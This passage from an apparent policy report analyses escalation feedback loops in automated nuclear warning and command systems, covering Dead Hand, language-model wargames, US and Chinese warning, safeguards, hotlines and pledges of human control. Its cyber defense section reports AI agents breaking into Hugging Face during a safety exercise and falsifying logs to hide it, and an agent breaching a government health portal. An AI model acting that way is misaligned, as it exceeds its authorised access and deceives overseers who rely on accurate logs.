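Payne has put his results online, so someone could compare opponents' responses after an accident with their responses when a player intended the same action and no accident occurred. If, on average, accidents raised A's action by 100 points and B's next action was 60 points higher than without an accident, B's reaction would be about 0.6. Multiplying this by A's reaction to B's accidents, measured the same way, would give a rough loop gain. There may be too few accidents for a precise estimate, but this method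 could separate reaction from disposition without a scripted opponent.

### The case for automated threats

Automation might also prevent escalation by making a threat so believable that nobody tests it. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack on another nuclear power may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would probably bring devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that a computer programmed to launch would do so despite that risk. A leader who relied on such a computer would resemble a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, so that only the other driver can swerve.

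The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, for a more defensive purpose. It was meant to deter attackers from trying to escape retaliation by killing the leaders in Moscow. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

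Schwartz and Horowitz tested the more aggressive use in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in the future and warns NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, against giving Estonia certain kinds of military help. Respondents randomly received either an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

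Both kinds of explicit threat were more credible than the ambiguous one and made respondents more willing to give in. All three samples also gave some evidence that an automated threat was more credible or more effective than one under human control, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarizes the result more strongly, saying that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The earlier wording is safer. Neither publication recommends building such systems, and the concern is that a country like Russia might be tempted to.

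Compared with ambiguous threats, automated ones also made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. A country that makes an automated threat might therefore win one confrontation but encourage its opponent to arm for the next.

Even if the threat works, it may prevent a war only by helping an invader keep what it has taken. That outcome would give other governments a reason to automate their own threats, though a military planner might call it stable because NATO stays out.

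### When both sides automate

Only one side in the survey was automated. The respondents were people who could imagine backing down, and Russia never reacted to their answers. The experiment therefore tested the threat under the conditions where it is most likely to work. If the other side has also irrevocably committed to an automated response, making the threat more credible does not help, because neither side can back down.

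Automating both sides adds another source of mistakes. If each system had a 2 percent chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would launch would be almost 4 percent. The other system would then have a real attack to detect. Members of the public, but not members of Parliament, thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could make a threat more effective, since this kind of coercion depends on the target believing that the risk is high.

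The danger of two opposing automated systems depends partly on what triggers them. The best argument for automation as a stabilizing measure applies to systems like Dead Hand. Two such systems would ignore each other's bomber alerts and respond only after a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership, so they would not escalate step by step in response to each other. By assuring retaliation, they might even reduce the pressure to launch on warning, as survivable forces do in Schelling's argument.

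Such a system could still be dangerous during a conventional war. CSIS warns that attacks on a rival's military networks could blind it and set off a Dead Hand system. Loss of contact with the leadership was one of the Soviet system's two conditions, so an attack on communications could meet it without a nuclear detonation.

A system designed for coercion would need a more sensitive trigger. To keep NATO out of Estonia, it would have to respond to movements of conventional troops, ships or aircraft, which often occur during a crisis for many reasons. If the system also treated the other side's precautions as preparations to intervene, it would recreate Raushenbakh's feedback loop, with a nuclear launch among the system's possible responses.

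Payne offers some evidence that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, the two sides often rated each other's declarations as credible, and the game ended in a knockout on turn 7. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going above nuclear signaling. With only one game of each kind, the comparison mainly suggests that the effect of credibility depends on what each side has credibly committed to do, such as automatically retaliating only after an attack or automatically matching every alert.

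### From games to real forces

In Payne's games, language models read descriptions of a crisis and played leaders with set personalities, one of them unpredictable, ambitious and fond of dramatic gestures. Warning software, by contrast, usually compares sensor readings with a preset threshold. The results are therefore more relevant to a language model advising a leader than to software tracking missiles. Even for advisers, the results may become outdated quickly, because newer versions have already replaced the models he tested, as he expected.

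Human players also know that nobody will die. The tension after the first casualties in RAND's game suggests that players do not ignore imaginary deaths, but those players were not risking their own families or cities. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis. People playing a wargame also lack much of that fear, so a finding that models are more aggressive than human players does not show how either would compare with a president frightened by a real crisis.

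The survey of members of Parliament has a similar weakness. Its respondents understood British politics much better than most experimental subjects would, but they judged a short description of a threat. A real cabinet would have intelligence reports, allies to consult and time to ask whether Russia had really put a computer in control of its weapons. It might decide that the automation was a bluff, which would remove the advantage Schwartz and Horowitz describe.

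It is easier to test software realistically than to test human fear. A program that recommends alert levels can run the same code in an exercise as on duty, provided it receives the same kinds of data. A government could therefore put its own program through both halves of the test, against a recording and against an opponent that reacts, though for the second half it would still have to guess how the real opponent reacts.

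## Automated links between opposing forces in 2026 and measures to interrupt them

Before a government can test its software against an opponent that reacts, it has to know which links in the real loop are automated. A signal passes from one side to the other through five links: detection, assessment, decision, a change in readiness, and the adversary's observation of that change. The public evidence for 2026 is strongest on detection and weakest on the rules that change readiness, even though those changes are what the adversary reacts to.

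| Link | What machines do in 2026 | Basis | Measure that acts on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find and track possible launches | Official descriptions of American systems; a US assessment of China's | An independent second sensor |
| Assessment | Help people separate real launches from false ones | Contracts, a request for bids and Chinese research papers | A separate verdict from each kind of sensor |
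| Decision to launch | Nothing, as far as is known, except that Russia's Perimeter may pass authority to an officer | Government statements and accounts of the Soviet system | Human authorization and more time |
| Change of readiness | Unclear; American bases went on alert automatically in 1979 | Almost nothing recent | Slower steps and automatic stand-down |
| Visibility to the adversary | Search images and other data for military activity | A request for bids and Chinese writings | Less visible steps and advance notice |

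### American warning and command

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, because operators still judge what the machines detect. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also discusses software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In Richardson's equations, all of these would lower g, the supply of stray signals.

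In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to bid on software that would identify space and missile threats by combining live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports (Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). The software would show its results within five seconds of receiving the data, or preferably two, and give each alert a confidence score. Alerts could go to an analyst who checks them, to an operator who supervises an automated process, or directly to other machines used for command and control, in which case an assessment could cause an action before anyone had looked at it. The request for bids does not show that a working system exists, or that anyone plans to connect it to nuclear forces.

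Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, has also described the integration of AI as part of the current modernization, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. That integration covers a wide range of uses, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning among the possible benefits. Predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will wear out, is not a link in the feedback loop between opposing systems.

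Faster processing makes a mistaken launch less likely only if a government gives officers the time saved to check the alarm instead of using it to act sooner. If alarms take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve and follow the exponential pattern used earlier, extending the checking time from 10 minutes to 12 reduces the share still unresolved from 5.7 percent to 3.2 percent.

The confidence scores may also be least reliable in a crisis, when they matter most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Suppose a program examines 1,000 harmless events a day in peacetime and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It gives a false alert about every ten days. If a crisis triples the number of harmless events and raises the error rate to one in 1,000, the program gives three false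 alerts a day, and officers might easily think the alerts confirm one another.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

China has built several large phased-array radars and infrared satellites that can detect incoming long-range missiles. The US Department of Defense concluded in December 2025 that China uses them so that it can launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) examines how China might avoid launching on a false alarm. There is little doubt about the equipment, but how Chinese officers would use it is mostly inferred.

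Richter and Tom infer that China probably does not require a satellite and a radar to confirm an attack separately, though it has the equipment for such a check. Chinese military writings stress rapid response, and the 2020 edition of an authoritative textbook has very little on false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, the director of an office in a missile-force research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

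Chinese researchers have also worked on data fusion, in which one program combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion reduces noise, speeds up detection and keeps working if one sensor fails, but officers may no longer be able to tell which sensor detected what.

Suppose a satellite and a radar each wrongly indicate an attack in one test out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so in the same test once in a million tests. Now suppose a single program combines their data, and something in the data makes it wrongly confirm an attack once in 10,000 tests. False confirmations become about a hundred times as common, even though the sensors are no less accurate.

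One weakness in the inference about China's rules is that technical journals naturally publish technical remedies, and a government that keeps its nuclear procedures secret could have a two-sensor rule that nobody discusses in public. Richter and Tom acknowledge that nobody can assess this with high confidence. They would change their view if they saw evidence that fused verdicts were only advisory, that separate programs assessed each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. So far they have found few such signs.

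They think China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against one. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would lead to more false alarms.

Even with people controlling launches, China's new posture could make the American-Chinese loop less stable. As an illustration, if American forces react at 1.6 times the Chinese level and Chinese forces at 0.5 times the American level, the loop gain is 0.8 and alerts fade. If better warning and faster procedures raise China's reaction to 0.7, the loop gain becomes 1.12 and alerts grow. During the Cold War, the Soviet missile force's habit of waiting may have restrained the loop by keeping the Soviet reaction low.

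A two-sensor rule would help less against weapons other than ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off little heat, so a satellite may not be able to confirm what a radar detects. Even a confirmed detection doesn't show what the weapon is carrying. One Chinese expert argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk cruise missile from a nuclear one after launch, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect such weapons mainly to shoot them down, which would keep these ambiguous signals out of the decision to retaliate.

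### Perimeter

The best-known system for automating part of a launch decision is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed and Russia inherited. It could pass launch authority to an official in a bunker. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, told a newspaper that the system was still on duty.

Most claims about Perimeter in 2026 go beyond this. Russia has a reason to exaggerate the system's abilities, since it can deter only an enemy who believes it works. No good public evidence shows that it uses modern AI, is permanently switched on, or could be activated by anything short of a nuclear explosion. If the old conditions still apply, Perimeter plays no part in the early steps of mutual escalation.

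The official in the bunker is a human in the loop, but he has unusually little opportunity to exercise judgment because he receives his authority only after losing contact with the people who could tell him that the sensors are wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have nevertheless argued for an American version of this system.

### Readiness and what the other side can see

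Governments publish very little about which steps short of a launch follow automatically from a warning. It is unclear whether American bases would still change their alert level on receiving an attack message, as they did in 1979. Public promises about human control usually cover the use of nuclear weapons but not these earlier steps.

Automation will probably also make these changes easier to see. According to Richter and Tom, a Chinese analyst wrote in 2024 that people tracking stealth aircraft could no longer keep up with the growing number of satellite images. The American request for bids also covers video and satellite images.

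Better observation can raise the loop gain even if neither side becomes more nervous. Suppose each side responds at 0.9 times the level it sees but notices only half of what the other does. The loop gain is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, and a persistent false sign of size 1 raises A to about 1.25. If both sides notice everything, the loop gain is 0.81 and A approaches 5.3. Better observation could also be calming, as in 1978, when the Soviets could apparently see that only the bombers were moving, but this depends on whether the software reports stationary forces as well as moving ones.

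### Missile, drone and cyber defense

Militaries give machines more autonomy in missile and drone defense, where waiting for a person may mean being hit. Many warships carry guns that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile automatically once the crew has selected that mode. Expensive interceptors are in short supply, so operators on land must also decide quickly which targets to shoot at. In July 2026, Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian to bring AI into air and missile defense, according to Military Times.

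Two opposing automated defenses do not necessarily form a dangerous loop. Shooting down a drone removes a threat, and the exchange ends there if the other side's software does not respond to the loss. The feedback becomes positive if the defense also fires automatically at the drone's launch site, or if the other side mistakes the interceptors for an attack. An armed force could therefore let software defend its own ships and bases but require a person to approve fire at targets on the other side. The drawback is that the launcher can keep firing while that person decides.

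There is plenty of evidence from the fighting in Ukraine and Iran that armed forces use AI for intelligence and targeting. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). But there is no well-documented case of two automated defenses escalating against each other while people only watched.

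Cyber defense may come closer to an automated link between opposing forces, because software can attack and respond without moving anything physical. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. The agents used OpenAI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

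These incidents show that software can start a disturbance that no government ordered, and the disturbance in Australia's case crossed a border. They do not show feedback, since no opposing system is known to have struck back. A defense that blocks hostile traffic mostly dampens the exchange. One that automatically breaks into the attacker's computers gives the other side a new attack to detect, and the original attack may have come through an innocent third party's machines. But if A's blocking cuts off a network that B uses to monitor its forces, B may interpret the loss of data as preparation for an attack.

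### What each safeguard changes and costs

Requiring a person to approve every increase in readiness delays a side's reaction. In the earlier models, delaying only the reactions slowed a runaway and did not make a stable loop unstable. The person may also recognize that the other side is responding to their own side's move, which weakens the reaction. But if standing down needs the same approval, damping is delayed too, which can cause growing swings. It would be safer to have people approve increases and let software carry out decreases. Human review also leaves less time to respond to a real attack. If a government has 15 minutes to assess a report and respond, a three-minute review uses a fifth of that time.

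Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack reduces false alarms from stray signals but makes a real attack easier to miss. If each sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks and their failures are independent, requiring both to agree detects about 90 percent, while accepting either one detects 99.75 percent. An attacker also needs to blind only one sensor to prevent confirmation. Counting a lost sensor as a sign of attack would remove this weakness, but a simple fault in one sensor could then confirm a false alarm from the other.

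Raising alert levels more slowly reduces a side's response to brief signals. Suppose a force covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its target alert level every minute. A false signal that lasts two minutes produces only 19 percent of the full response, so the other side has much less to react to. If the signal persists, the force still nearly reaches its target level. The slower force is more exposed during a surprise attack, and its commanders might want to start raising the alert earlier to compensate.

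Since 1998, India has promoted a stronger version of this at the United Nations, with a resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Taking weapons off alert would remove many opportunities for a mistaken launch in calm periods. In a crisis, each government might want to put its weapons back on alert before the other did, which would be a conspicuous danger sign.

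Governments can also cut the loop gain by taking precautions that are less visible to the other side, such as checking communications instead of starting engines. However, hidden measures cannot serve as a deliberate signal of the kind the United States sent in 1978, and an adversary that discovers them may conclude that a surprise attack is under way.

Automatic stand-down adds damping, for example by letting an alert expire after an hour unless new evidence justifies renewing it. In the crisis example from Richardson's equations, A settled at 10.67. Raising damping on both sides from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers this to 3.9, even if suspicion and stray signals stay high.

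The timer would have to run regardless of the other side's reactions, or two sides stuck partway up Raushenbakh's scale would keep renewing each other's alerts. But an attacker who knew the rule could wait for the alert to expire, or disguise preparations as a reaction. A government could make the expiry time unpredictable or let an officer extend the alert, though an anxious officer might do so every time.

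All of these drawbacks are smaller for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, because a three-minute review or a missed radar track puts it at less risk.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It has always carried written messages, which someone has to compose, send, translate and show to a leader. It could interrupt an alert that lasts hours or days, but it is much less suitable for a missile warning that leaves 15 minutes to respond, and useless against a feedback loop that takes seconds.

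In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to tell the other immediately if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with that system, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. Such a message could help explain an alert before the other side responded to it. But a government planning an attack would also deny it, so a message is most useful when the recipient can check it, for instance by confirming that only the bases named in the message are active.

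A communication channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse contact to show anger or because its officials have not yet agreed on what to say. Both situations are likely during a crisis.

Advance notice of a missile test lets officers expect the signal and discount it, instead of having to interpret it under time pressure. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, including the launch and impact areas. The notice still has to reach the people at the radar, which probably did not happen before the Norwegian rocket launch in 1995. A separate 1989 agreement covers some major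 exercises with strategic bombers. Neither agreement can cover an unplanned precaution taken in response to a false alarm, which is how a feedback loop usually begins.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

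The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents did not specify when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. On November 11, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the direct channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it a proposal under development. None of these reports shows that the channel was operating by mid-November.

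Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

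Triolo's arrangement is too slow for software that reacts to other software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and the company established a week later, on July 20, that its agents had probably carried it out. Under the arrangement, OpenAI would then have had to tell its government, which would have had to decide whether to tell the other side.

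The channel could still interrupt a slower loop that begins afterward. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. The damage takes seconds, but the Chinese government may take days to decide whether the act was deliberate and whether to retaliate. A prompt, believable explanation over the channel could prevent retaliation. It would be more convincing if the United States shared logs that China could check, though American officials might hesitate to reveal how their systems work.

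| Measure | When the information arrives | Loops it could plausibly interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notice | At least a day before a planned test | Alerts that the test would otherwise cause |
| Warning under the 1971 agreement | Minutes, if the sender acts at once | A missile warning, with little time to spare |
| Leaders' hotline | Minutes to hours | Alerts and crises that last hours or days |
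| AI-incident channel | Unknown; possibly days, if companies must first find the cause | Government retaliation after a cyber incident |

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement could help by ruling out a fully automatic launch in advance, provided each side believes the other. Communication delays don't affect it because it doesn't carry information during a crisis. But it has no inspection procedure and does not cover assessments or changes in readiness before a launch decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former American officials, presents the agreement as only a starting point.

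Chatham House suggests extending the promise to every nuclear-armed state, or having each make its own. India came close to this in October 2026, when its delegate told a United Nations meeting that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries support a broader initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

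In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and not only of the decision to launch. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and most of the governments that own the systems have not accepted this one even as a political commitment, though a vote against it does not mean that a government wants automatic launch.

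The same gap appeared a year later at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Seventy-five member states called for full human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For a feedback loop, a promise that no base will raise its alert level without an order from a named officer might be one such safeguard, and it would be more useful than another general statement about launch.

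### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Lin (2025) notes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that many countries have promised in some form to keep a human in the loop, and asks what the phrase means. A president who makes the final decision may depend entirely on information selected by officers and software.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* describes three ways this could happen, none of which requires giving a machine launch authority: AI could magnify blind spots in human thinking, make escalation faster and overwhelm leaders with information.

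Too much information is a problem partly because advisers have limited time to check it. If checking a report takes two minutes and a leader has ten, advisers working on one report at a time can check five. If software delivers twenty important-looking reports, they must leave fifteen unchecked, and the software's ranking may determine which ones. A program that shows fewer reports saves time but gives people less chance to notice what it has left out.

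Deference to machines can cancel out improvements in their accuracy. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work to argue that even very accurate systems lead experts to verify less and consider fewer explanations. Suppose a warning system gives ten false alarms a year and officers reject nine. A better system gives only two, but officers who have come to trust it reject only one, so one false alarm a year still gets through.

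An incident during the 2026 war with Iran shows how this can happen between nuclear powers. Keating recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when the mistake was discovered. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war. People were in charge throughout, and they launched a military operation based on the mistaken report. People may also have caught the error, but the published account does not explain how it was discovered or what the AI contributed.

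Conventional targeting offers more evidence that people defer to automated systems. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system called Lavender, despite signs that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The comparison with nuclear warning is imperfect because American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, whereas a serious nuclear warning is rare and gets the full attention of senior officers. But those officers would have only minutes to respond and almost no experience of real attacks.

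AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* emphasizes human decisions. It is reasonable to doubt that governments will willingly give up control of their most powerful weapons, and the known record supports that doubt, but this argument addresses only the fear of a machine launching on its own. Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports that specialists also fear leaders will rely on AI so heavily that they follow its instructions to launch.

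Human control therefore seems necessary but insufficient. In 1983, Perroots had several days, knowledge of NATO's exercise and the option of doing nothing. An officer with three minutes and a single combined verdict has the same formal authority but much less ability to use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if AI left so little time that people had to rely on it to keep up.

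In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates call for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two people help most if they use different evidence. If each would wrongly accept one false alarm in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a hundred. If they look at the same misleading display, the second person may add almost no protection against a false alarm.

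The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of a country's nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. Reviewers could count how often officers overrule their software, measure how long a stand-down takes, and find any alert that spreads without a person's approval. But a review would cover only one side, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) warned that AI command systems might remain unpredictable even after careful testing, particularly when two of them interact.
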